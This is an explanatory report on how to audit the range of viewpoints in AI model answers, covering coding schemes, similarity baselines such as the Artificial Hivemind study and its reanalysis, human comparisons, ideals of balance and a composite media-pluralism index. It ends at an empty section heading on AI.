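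This shows what models leave out of a text, but an aspect or perspective in this sense is not always an opinion. Reviewers who loved an ending and reviewers who hated it may write reviews with similar emphasis. The researchers inspected the groups and found one that contained a sentence with the opposite sentiment to the rest.

In their study of climate solutions, Peter and colleagues looked for missing topics. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution, using 64 wordings, and collected 92,800 answers. A model extracted keywords from the answers. The researchers sorted 12,000 keywords into 48 topics by hand, with help from software. The software then assigned each of the other 83,568 to the most similar topic.

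They then estimated how post-training changed the odds of each topic appearing, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings. The odds are the probability that a topic appears divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a solution appears in 20% of answers, its odds are 0.25, and if post-training halves those odds, it will appear in about 11%. A regulator could use such estimates to identify solutions that assistants mention less often after post-training.

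The study compares answers from before and after post-training, so a solution that was already absent before can't show up as a loss. Many of the prompts also asked for a single sentence, so a typical answer has room for only one or two solutions. The study therefore measures what a model mentions by default, and the same model might list all 48 topics if asked for a list.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their list of views from Reddit rather than from the models. They split the comments in about 1,200 discussions into single claims, grouped the claims, and checked which groups a model's answer expressed. This finds views that every model omits, provided somebody on Reddit has expressed them. A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed, and the researchers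 agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit.

Researchers can also avoid grouping texts into categories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses. Researchers using this method have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match, so some of the judgement goes into the similarity measure instead of the codebook.

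### Three positions or twelve

Suppose an auditor has two answers to the question of whether to close the high street to cars. Answer A says that closure would clean the air and make crossing safer but that shops might lose trade, and suggests closing the street only at weekends. Answer B gives four reasons to close the street and four to keep it open, but no compromise.

A short codebook has three positions: close the street, keep it open, and compromise. A longer one divides each into four. Supporters of closure may want clean air, safety, quiet or space for cafés. Opponents may worry about trade, disabled drivers, traffic on other streets or the cost to the council. The compromises are weekend closure, a charge, a buses-only rule and fixed hours for deliveries.

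| | Three positions | Twelve positions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Answer B | 2 of 3 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

Answer A is broader under the short codebook but narrower under the long one. The short codebook is suited to checking whether residents learn that a compromise exists, and the long one to checking whether they hear the reasons on each side.

The same thing happened with the book reviews. The table shows the results when Majer and colleagues asked models to write from the perspectives of many invented people.

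| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The ranking by aspects is the reverse of the ranking by perspectives. Neighbouring models are close and results varied a lot between books, so the complete reversal may be partly luck, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 is large on both measures. One possible explanation is that reviews that each touch on everything end up resembling one another. Human reviews covered 97.6% of perspectives, so every model was narrow on that measure, but Gemini had almost no gap on aspects.

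Overton coverage has a similar problem, since the software sets the number of viewpoints separately for each question. Covering one viewpoint gives a score of 0.33 on transgender rights and 0.05 on firing government workers. An auditor can at least prevent choices that favor a particular result by fixing the codebook before reading the answers and publishing scores at two levels of detail.

### Mentions, arguments and refusals

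A codebook also needs a rule for how much text a viewpoint must receive to count. Suppose an answer makes nine claims in favour of closing the high street and then adds that some shopkeepers object. If any mention counts, the answer covers both sides. If the score depends on shares of claims, the split is 90% to 10%, and the effective number of views is 1.22. The second method is more informative here, but a developer could raise the score by adding trivial claims to the side with fewer.

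Asking people whether they feel represented avoids both problems, since a shopkeeper is unlikely to feel represented by half a sentence. This may explain why two audits reached such different verdicts. *An AI-Powered Audit*, by the civil society group Democracy Reporting International, tested ChatGPT4, Claude, Falcon 7b, Gemini and Llama on contested political, social and economic questions. AI graders scored the answers for pluralism, and people reviewed the results. The audit concluded that several of the models were highly pluralistic by default, although they had trouble representing views in a balanced way. They did worst on questions about the state's role, especially in using force and in the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the average model covered well under half of viewpoints. The two audits used different models and questions, but an answer can also convey several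 perspectives without satisfying the people who hold them.

Even a small change in a judge's instructions can replace one standard with the other. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to give several perspectives in one answer. The researchers tested these models on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark with an AI judge, but rewrote the judge's instructions. The judge originally rated how well an answer would represent one particular user. The new instructions emphasised whether the answer included that user's perspective among others. The researchers acknowledge that this changes what the benchmark measures, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

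An auditor could keep the distinction by recording whether each view is absent, mentioned or supported with a reason, and separately whether the answer recommends it. "Shopkeepers say that closure would hurt trade" should not be extracted as "closure would hurt trade", because the assistant only reported the claim. Concessions are harder to record, because a sentence like "Closure would hurt some shops, but it is worth it" gives an argument against closure but still supports closure. *PerSpectra*, a test built from 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics, found that models often misclassify concessions and overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains.

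Coverage also rewards answers that list as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that an evaluation should check whether people support the listed views or regard them as defensible. Otherwise, an assistant could score well under any codebook by adding positions that nobody holds.

Refusals need their own rule. If a model refuses 20 times out of 100 and its other answers each cover half of the viewpoints, its average coverage is 0.5 if the auditor leaves the refusals out and 0.4 if they count as zero. Treating refusal as a position is worse, because if the other 80 answers all argue for closure, the effective number of positions rises from 1 to 1.47 even though users have heard only one view. It is clearer to report the refusal rate separately, and to count an answer as a refusal only if it withholds both the arguments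 and a recommendation.

Refusals can also be evidence of narrowing. An assistant that will write a speech for closing the high street but not one against it has a narrower range than may be apparent from its ordinary answers. *Coordinates of Capability* describes a method by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi that maps which political views a model will express and which it will refuse to express. The width of that range is separate from the position of its centre.

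### Can a model code other models' answers?

Human coders also disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can match them. When two people rated the quality of the claims that Wright and colleagues extracted, their ratings had a correlation of 0.74. Their ratings of the groups of claims had a correlation of 0.44. The AI judges' correlations with the final human labels were 0.60 for claims and 0.68 for groups.

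The choice of coder can determine which topics seem to be missing. Peter and colleagues annotated 195 answers by hand and tested two models on them: GPT-5-mini found 94% of the keywords, and Llama 3.1 70B found 70%. They chose GPT-5-mini and checked that the keywords it missed did not all belong to one topic. This check matters more than the average, because if a coder always misses nuclear power, the topic will seem to be missing from every model's answers.

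False alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose a coder wrongly detects a view in 5% of the answers that lack it. In a sample of 50 answers that never mention the view, the coder has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of detecting it at least once. An auditor who only checks whether a rare view ever appears will therefore almost always conclude that it does. A person should read the answers the coder flags as containing the view.

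Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace their participants. For each person, the model received a written opinion and seven of their ratings, and predicted the eighth. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly lower than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between coverage scores based on human ratings and those based on Gemini's, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings with Gemini's at a time and averaging the results. Seven of the eight models therefore kept their human ratings in every comparison. Ranking all eight models by their Gemini-based scores in the published table gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking based on human ratings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The eight scores are close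 together, so small errors can reorder them, but a developer who used Gemini's ratings to choose between similar models could easily pick the wrong one.

The researchers later used the same judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. So there is no sign that the judge, itself a Gemini model, favoured Gemini models, although the problem with the ranking applies to these scores too.

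Models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than a person. The greatest risk is with views that are rare in training data, because the assistant may leave them out and the coder may fail to recognise them. The survey of pluralistic alignment recommends validating AI judges especially on unfamiliar perspectives. Researchers could, for example, ask people who hold uncommon views to describe them in their own words, then insert these passages into ordinary answers and count how many the coder finds.

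### How wording and language change the count

An assistant's score depends on the prompts used. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when the user revealed a belief. An audit that uses only neutral questions will therefore overestimate the range of views a user gets after writing "I think the council is right to close the high street". Prompts can also widen the range. When Majer and colleagues asked Gemini to write as different people, its coverage of aspects rose from 71.8% to 97.9%. The higher figure shows what the model can produce, but the lower one is closer to what users get if they ask plainly.

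Asking each question in many wordings reduces the risk that one odd phrase determines the result, but the wordings should also resemble what people type. An auditor could test neutral questions, questions that reveal the user's belief, and explicit requests for several views, and report the results for each type separately.

Democracy Reporting International asked its questions in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian and found no significant difference in pluralism, though Serbian scored highest on average. The scores may reflect the answers accurately, or the AI graders may have been more lenient in Serbian. An auditor could check for this by translating a set of answers, having the graders score both versions, and comparing the scores.

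Wright and colleagues questioned the models only in English, but compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local version significantly more for any of them. Letting models draw on web pages helped most with topics from a few countries, including the United States, probably because the researchers had searched from there.

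The codebook can have the same bias as the answers. If an auditor builds it from English texts and then translates it, positions that exist only in the Serbian debate will have no category, and the coder will not report them as missing.

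## Choosing what to compare the answers with

An auditor needs a baseline to interpret a similarity score, meaning a level of similarity or variety to compare it with. Suppose an assistant's answers about the high street have an average similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. That would be remarkable for answers to unrelated questions, but it might be ordinary for people's answers to this one. A baseline can describe what happens elsewhere, such as how much people's own answers vary, or set an ideal, such as equal space for every view.

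### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from a study whose baseline other researchers now dispute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used real conversations with GPT-4 to collect 26,070 questions that each had many acceptable answers. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

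A single model's answers to the same question were very similar. In 79% of cases, its 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, while a baseline of answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

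The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

They also tried min-p sampling, a way of drawing tokens meant to add variety, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

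In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They argued that the baseline was too easy to beat. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

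One proposal was to compare answers that express different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. One way to find such pairs was to have an AI model label each answer's main idea, which was done for 15 questions. The other was to group the embeddings of answers with clustering software, which was done for 50 questions.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
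|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different clusters (software) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, all pairs (the original study, with min-p) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas therefore passed the 0.8 similarity threshold. Much of the similarity comes from the answers addressing the same question in the same language at a similar length.

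Some of the effect remains, because the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. If 20% of different-idea pairs and all same-idea pairs score above 0.8, then about 52% of all pairs must share an idea to bring the total to 61.2%. With the 32% figure, the share is 43%. These are minimums, since some same-idea pairs will score below 0.8. The probability that two answers share an idea is the HHI of ideas, so the effective number of ideas would be at most about two.

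This is only a rough estimate because each original pair came from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of many models. A model's habits of phrasing could therefore account for some of the gap.

The reanalysis also suggests that no single threshold will work for every question. The typical similarity of answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 questions, and it was above 0.8 on 11 of them. Similarity is also a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

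Another result in the original study has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. If each model had answered in its own way, all 50 would have come from one model. If the models' answers were indistinguishable, the number would be about 22, the same as for 50 answers drawn at random. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 writers with truly different ideas, so it is hard to say whether eight is a lot.

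### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for metaphors about time with 15 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI model recorded what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| | Newer set of models | Original models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
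| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 7.11 |

The answers contained one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters described in the original study. This correction hardly shows that the models are diverse.

The effective numbers look reassuringly high only because the researchers counted every metaphor in an answer separately. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number was 1.86. In the original data, one model, which answered with long brainstorming lists, produced more than a third of all the metaphors. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05. An auditor could avoid this problem by giving each answer the same total weight, however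 many views it lists.

Menus help the people who receive them, but few models offer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro included a menu in 86% of its answers, and the five OpenAI models never did.

Variety also depended on the topic. The most common idea appeared in 68% of the labelled answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. An auditor who tested only one question could therefore report much more or less variety depending on the question.

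Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the conclusion about training. The failure of one sampling method doesn't show that every remedy short of retraining will fail, and they argue that min-p has never been shown to increase variety. They tried five new wordings of the request. The most effective, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread.

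However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the AI model could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. Rewording clearly changed the embeddings but may have added few ideas. A company could improve an embedding-based score by rewording answers, without telling its users anything new.

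Jiang and colleagues have not replied directly. They revised their paper on 6 October 2026, about a week after the reanalysis appeared, and softened some of its wording on the clusters, the baseline and training. They don't cite the reanalysis in the revision, but they acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of creative variation and that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple.

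### How similar are people's answers?

Neither the original study nor the reanalysis compares models with people. This matters for the time example because people might choose the river as often as models do, given that it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the questions, but did not use the answers because they suspected that most were AI-generated.

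Other studies do have human baselines. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped.

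The average similarity was 0.1536 for people working alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, which fits later evidence that post-training narrows answers. The increase was still only 8%. The writers could reject the model's suggestions, and the model wrote only about a third of the text. The parts people wrote themselves did not become more alike.

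Later studies compared people's texts with texts written entirely by models, and found larger differences. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked 23 open-weight models questions that people had already answered in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model.

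The fairest comparison, between different people and different models, gives a gap of about 0.09, far smaller than the gap between 0.8 and the random pairs in the Hivemind study. The figure for repeated answers has no human counterpart, because nobody asked the same person the same question 50 times. Each question also had only about three human answers, which were usually shorter than the models' answers. The gap between people and models was wider in languages that the models handled well and smallest in Basque, so models that are better at a language may not give more varied answers in it.

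The contrast is starker in fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories people had posted on a Reddit forum with stories ten models wrote from the same 44 prompts. Software selected which of two candidate stories was closer in plot to a third story. When the third story and one candidate came from the same model, the software selected that candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When people had written both, it selected the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. A person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, perhaps because models write plots near the human average.

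The human figure depended heavily on which models' stories the human stories were compared with. In a second test that kept only confident judgements, it was 6.8% against stories from leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, 21.6% against those from mid-sized open models, and 50% against those from small ones. The human stories came from the same collection each time. A regulator using this method would have to keep the comparison group fixed from year to year, or people's stories would seem to change whenever a developer released a new model.

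Thennal D K and Hatzel also found that raising the temperature or telling models what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied. This may not conflict with the reanalysis, where rewording succeeded mainly in the embeddings, because a story's style can change without its plot changing.

The same pattern appears in more practical tasks. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), maths problems written by models were 41% to 112% more similar to one another than problems written by people, and feedback on essays was 27% to 50% more similar. When the researchers masked superficial differences in the feedback, the gap widened to 48% to 59%. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments, compared with 25% of people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tests more alike than people's, after allowing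 for differences in structure.

Together these studies make it likely that models' answers vary less than people's, but that the gap is smaller than the Hivemind baseline suggested. Most of them concern stories, lessons and creativity tests. Only Padmakumar and He studied argumentative writing, and they found a small effect with models that are now very old. None of the studies shows how many positions on a public question people would raise but models leave out.

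If suitable human answers are unavailable, an auditor can compare a model with the same model before post-training, as Peter and colleagues did with climate solutions. They preferred this to using a collection of human texts, which would have been written for different audiences and purposes. They also argue that the comparison understates how far models have narrowed relative to people, because the earlier version already simplifies what its training texts contain. A model without post-training often wanders off the subject, which can look like variety, so Peter and colleagues compared only keywords about climate solutions.

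### When sameness is correct

People's answers can be more varied than a model's without being better. A hundred people asked for the capital of Australia would give more varied answers than a good model, because some would wrongly say Sydney.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight types and defines what counts as useful variety for each. Here are five of the types, with examples about the high street.

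| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | How many cars used the street last year? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a town that has closed its high street. | The town |
| Problem with a known solution | How much would the council lose in parking fees? | The method, not the result |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why did the council propose closure? | The factual perspective |
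| Advice or opinion | Should the council close the street? | The view |

An auditor who pooled all five would get a meaningless average, because an assistant could score well by varying the number of cars while always giving the same opinion on closure.

To test their scheme, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. AI judges given the type of request agreed closely with the people (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings). They matched the majority verdict every time on requests for advice or opinions, but on encyclopaedia questions they did little better than embeddings, scoring between 0.76 and 0.87 compared with 0.79. The differences between types are uncertain because each type had only 15 pairs.

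Encyclopaedia questions are also where mistakes are most likely to mislead. Jain and colleagues warn that a model which tries to vary its answers to them could misrepresent history. An assistant can describe the council's reasons for a proposal from several angles, but some accounts of them are false.

Many real questions combine several types. "Is closing the high street a good idea?" is a request for an opinion, but a useful answer also includes predictions of the effects on traffic and trade, so an auditor could not apply one standard to the whole answer.

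### Three ideals for a divided town

Even on a pure matter of opinion, an auditor needs to know what mix of views an answer should contain. Suppose 70% of residents want to close the high street to traffic, 25% want to keep it open and 5% want to charge drivers. An assistant writes a 400-word answer on what the council should do.

| Ideal | Close | Keep open | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 133 words | 133 words | 133 words |
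| In proportion to support | 280 words | 100 words | 20 words |
| Coverage of all reasonable views | Enough to make the case | Enough to make the case | Enough to make the case |

*Equal space* gives a small group the same chance to persuade as a large one. It suits a debate in which arguments should count for more than the number of supporters. But each side's share depends on how the auditor divides up the views. If the auditor counts daily closure and weekend closure as separate views, there are four views instead of three, and closure gets half the space instead of a third. A campaign group could gain space for its side by inventing variations on its position.

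*Proportional space* avoids this, because closure gets 70% no matter how many versions of it there are. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* applies the same idea to a model's whole set of answers. Under what it calls distributional pluralism, the model should give each view as often as people in a chosen population hold it. In this example, the model could argue for closure in 70 answers out of 100, for keeping the street open in 25 and for charging in five.

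Distributional pluralism suits a model that stands in for a population, for example when a researcher uses it to predict survey results. Models often do badly at this. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared people's ratings on a six-point scale with those of models playing people from the same country. Americans used the equivalent of 4.94 equally common ratings, while models playing Americans used only 2.79. The gaps for Mexico and Chile were similar. The models' ratings also correlated on average at 0.72 with one another but only 0.47 with people's.

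It is less suitable for informing citizens. A resident who asked such a model once would have a 5% chance of hearing the case for charging drivers, and would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance. Including all three views in each answer helps, but 20 words is barely enough to mention charging, let alone defend it. Somebody must also choose whose opinions the model copies, since the town's residents, its shopkeepers and the commuters who drive through it probably have different ones. If many residents form their views by asking the assistant, a model that copies current opinion may help keep that opinion unchanged.

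*Coverage of all reasonable views* is the ideal behind Overton coverage. It requires enough space to present the case for each reasonable view, but doesn't specify how to divide the rest of the answer. It can also include a view that nobody in the survey held, such as moving the bus station. Deciding which views are reasonable is difficult. Requiring some public support may exclude new ideas, but without that requirement the auditor has no clear point at which to stop adding views.

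An assistant can combine these ideals. In a 400-word answer, it could give each of the three views 80 words and divide the other 160 in proportion to support, for totals of 192, 120 and 88 words. Or it could give the views equal space and report the survey figures, so that readers don't assume the views have equal support.

Auditors can easily overlook the choice of ideal because the standard indices already build one in. The effective number is highest when all views have equal shares. Here it is 3 for equal space and 1.80 for proportional space. An auditor who treats a higher score as better has therefore chosen equal space as the ideal, perhaps unintentionally, and will mark down an assistant that reflects public opinion exactly.

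### When the evidence favours one side

Giving opposing views equal space can mislead people about questions of fact, which critics of journalism call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation as explanations. Those articles would have scored highly on a count of viewpoints, even though climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted that humans were contributing to the warming.

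Proportional space does not solve this, since the public can be wrong. Suppose nine out of ten good studies find that closing a street reduces pollution there, but only half of residents believe it. An assistant that followed public opinion would misrepresent the research. Coverage works better, but only if the auditor uses the evidence to decide which claims are reasonable.

Each answer should report that most studies find an improvement in air quality and that some do not. All the answers would then be nearly identical, and an auditor should count that as a success. If the assistant instead tried to match the evidence by predicting cleaner air in nine answers out of ten and no change in the tenth, its answers would look accurate as a whole but would mislead one user in ten.

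The evidence settles only the factual part of the dispute, though. An assistant that treated the pollution studies as proof that the council should act would present a factual consensus as a political one. An auditor can guard against both errors by judging factual claims against the research and positions against the ideal of pluralism the regulator has chosen.

This requires someone to decide what the research shows, and many regulators will not want that role. They could leave it to independent scientists and exclude questions on which those scientists disagree about the state of the evidence. The audit would then cover fewer questions but be easier to defend.

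### Making the ideal explicit

Researchers who study news recommenders, the software that picks articles for each reader, have faced the same choice. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes four models of democracy, each of which calls for a different kind of diversity.

- In the *liberal* model, people decide for themselves what they need, so a recommender should serve their interests.
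- In the *participatory* model, citizens need a shared knowledge of public affairs and of the views that their society holds.
- In the *deliberative* model, they need to hear competing arguments on equal terms and in a calm tone.
- In the *critical* model, they need to hear from people whom the mainstream ignores, even if the tone is angry.

In the high street example, a participatory recommender might show views in proportion to their support, a deliberative one might show them equally, and a critical one might give the 5% who want charges more space than either of the others would.

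In *RADio*, Sanne Vrijenhoek, Gabriel Bénédict and colleagues (2022) turned these ideas into five metrics, each comparing two distributions. The last column shows how each metric might apply to assistants.

| Metric | What it compares in a recommender | For assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Recommended articles and the reader's past choices | The answer and what the user usually asks for |
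| Fragmentation | The news that different readers receive | The answers that different users receive |
| Activation | Emotional intensity of recommended and available articles | Emotional intensity of the answer and its sources |
| Representation | Viewpoints in recommended and available articles | Viewpoints in the answer and in a chosen reference |
| Alternative voices | Presence of minority groups in recommended and available articles | Presence of minority groups in the answer and its sources |

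Whether a high score is good or bad depends on the model of democracy used to judge it. For example, high fragmentation may be acceptable in the liberal model, where readers follow their own interests, but it is a failure in the participatory model, where they need common knowledge.

The metrics use a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(x) is view x's share of the answers, Q(x) is its share in the reference, and M(x) is the average of the two, then

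JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

If a view has a share of zero in one distribution, it adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no views in common. The table shows the results for four assistants in the divided town.

| Assistant | Views in one answer | Divergence from equal shares | Divergence from 70/25/5 |
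|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues for closure | 1 | 0.459 | 0.169 |
| Argues one view at a time, in proportion to support | 1 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Argues one view at a time, equally often | 1 | 0 | 0.137 |
| Gives all three views equal space in every answer | 3 | 0 | 0.137 |

With public opinion as the reference, the assistant that always argues for closure scores only slightly worse than the one that gives all three views in every answer, because its answers match the largest group. The formula also has no special penalty for leaving out a small group. The last two assistants get identical scores, as they would on the effective number, so a regulator would need to report each answer's coverage alongside the divergence.

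*RADio* also takes order into account, because readers pay more attention to the top of a list. One method is to divide each item's weight by its position. If an answer gives the three views equal space but puts closure first, keeping the street open second and charging third, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 55%, 27% and 18% of the total, so the answer no longer counts as equal. The assistant could correct this by varying the order between answers, but each user would still see one view first.

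The main obstacle to using these metrics on assistants is finding a reference to compare the answers with. A newspaper's recommender chooses from a known set of articles, so researchers can compare what it picked with what it could have picked, but an assistant has no such set. Comparing an assistant's answer with the pages it retrieved would show whether the model dropped views as it wrote. But if the search found only articles in favour of a proposed closure, and the answer repeated them faithfully, the divergence would be zero. To detect the missing views, an auditor would need a second reference from outside the assistant, such as a survey of residents or a list of positions drawn up with the groups involved.

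## Composite risk scores and their extension to AI

Each measure so far scores one thing, such as audience shares, citations or the positions in a set of answers. A composite index combines many measures, including some for conditions that are hard to count, such as whether journalists can work safely. Europe's best-known example is the *Media Pluralism Monitor*, produced by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom. It scores risks to pluralism rather than pluralism itself, using about 200 questions per country, and the results are published in 31 country reports. The Monitor grew out of a 2009 study by Valcke, Lefever and colleagues for the European Commission, which cites the Monitor in its annual reports on the rule of law.

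### How answers become a percentage

The Monitor divides its questions among four areas. The last column gives the scores from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Denmark 2026* (2026).

| Area | Examples of what it covers | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | Freedom of expression, journalists' safety, independent regulators | 17% |
| Market Plurality | Concentration, finances, owners' influence on editors | 62% |
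| Political Independence | Political control of outlets, public broadcasters, election coverage | 24% |
| Social Inclusiveness | Minorities, local media, gender equality, media literacy | 33% |
| Country score | Average of the four areas | 34% |

Researchers in each country answer the questions, mostly by choosing low, medium or high risk, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Monitor turns these numbers into a country score.

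1. Average the answers to related questions into a sub-indicator. The questions are of different types (legal, economic and socio-political), and a type with *n* questions gets a weight of √*n*.
2. Average the sub-indicators into an indicator, of which each area has five. Scores of 0% and 100% become 3% and 97%, to avoid suggesting certainty.
3. Average the five indicators into an area score.
4. Average the four areas into a country score.

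The square root reduces the influence of a large group of questions relative to a small one. Suppose four legal questions average 0.25 and one question about practice scores 1. The legal group gets a weight of 2 and the practice group a weight of 1, so the result is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/3, or 0.5. A plain average of the five answers would be 0.4.

The 2025 edition sorted scores into six bands: very low risk (up to 16%), low (17–33%), medium-low (34–50%), medium-high (51–66%), high (67–83%) and very high (84% or more). The percentages are averages, not probabilities, so Denmark's 34% means that its answers were on average about a third of the way from low risk to high.

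Lusa's *Portugal* (2026) reports an EU average of 49% in the 2026 edition, published in June. Sweden scored lowest, at 26%, followed by Germany at 30%. BROD's *Media Pluralism, Media Freedom, and Media Literacy in Bulgaria and Romania* gives scores of 75% for Hungary and 71% for Malta. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom found that the greatest risk in Europe was concentration, both among media companies and among the digital intermediaries through which people reach them.

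### One indicator from question to score

The "plurality of media providers" indicator covers concentration among media companies. For this indicator, the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2026 Questionnaire* (2026) has five questions about the law and eight about the combined share of the four largest owners or news brands. A share below 40% counts as low risk and one above 60% as high risk. For all media together, the cut-offs are 25% and 50%.

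The table applies the 2026 questions and the 2025 calculation method to an invented country. The four media sectors are weighted by how much people use them, and the weights always add up to 4. In this example, television accounts for 40% of use, online news 35%, radio 15% and newspapers 10%.

| Sub-indicator | Findings | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safeguards | Answers of 0.5, 1, 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
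| Television and video | Top four have 75% of revenue, 70% of audience | 1 | 1.6 |
| Radio | 58% of revenue, 52% of audience | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Newspapers | 65% of revenue, 58% of readership | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Online news | 38% of audience | 0 | 1.4 |
| All media together | 45% of revenue | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 3.2. Dividing by the total weight of 6 gives 53%, or medium-high risk.

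The cut-offs have a large effect on the indicator. It would rise from 53% to 65% if the top four online brands' share of the audience grew from 38% to 42%, but it would not change if the top four television owners' share of revenue grew from 75% to 100%.

Roberta Carlini, who supervises the Monitor's market area, acknowledges the weaknesses of the top-four share, but most countries lack the data to calculate the HHI. Starting with the 2024 edition, the Centre raised the cut-offs for individual sectors from 25% and 50% to 40% and 60%. Carlini explains that the new figures are closer to those in research on competition, and that almost every country was at high risk under the old ones, which made the results hard to tell apart. With the old cut-offs, the invented country would score 72% instead of 53%, with no change in ownership.

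Countries' results were still similar after the change. In 2025, twenty EU countries were at very high risk on this indicator and the other seven were at high risk. Adding assistants as another sector would make the scores even less informative. In the five-assistant market described earlier, the top four have 95% of use, so the sector would be at high risk whether the assistants all gave the same view or each covered every view.

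### What the Monitor asks about AI

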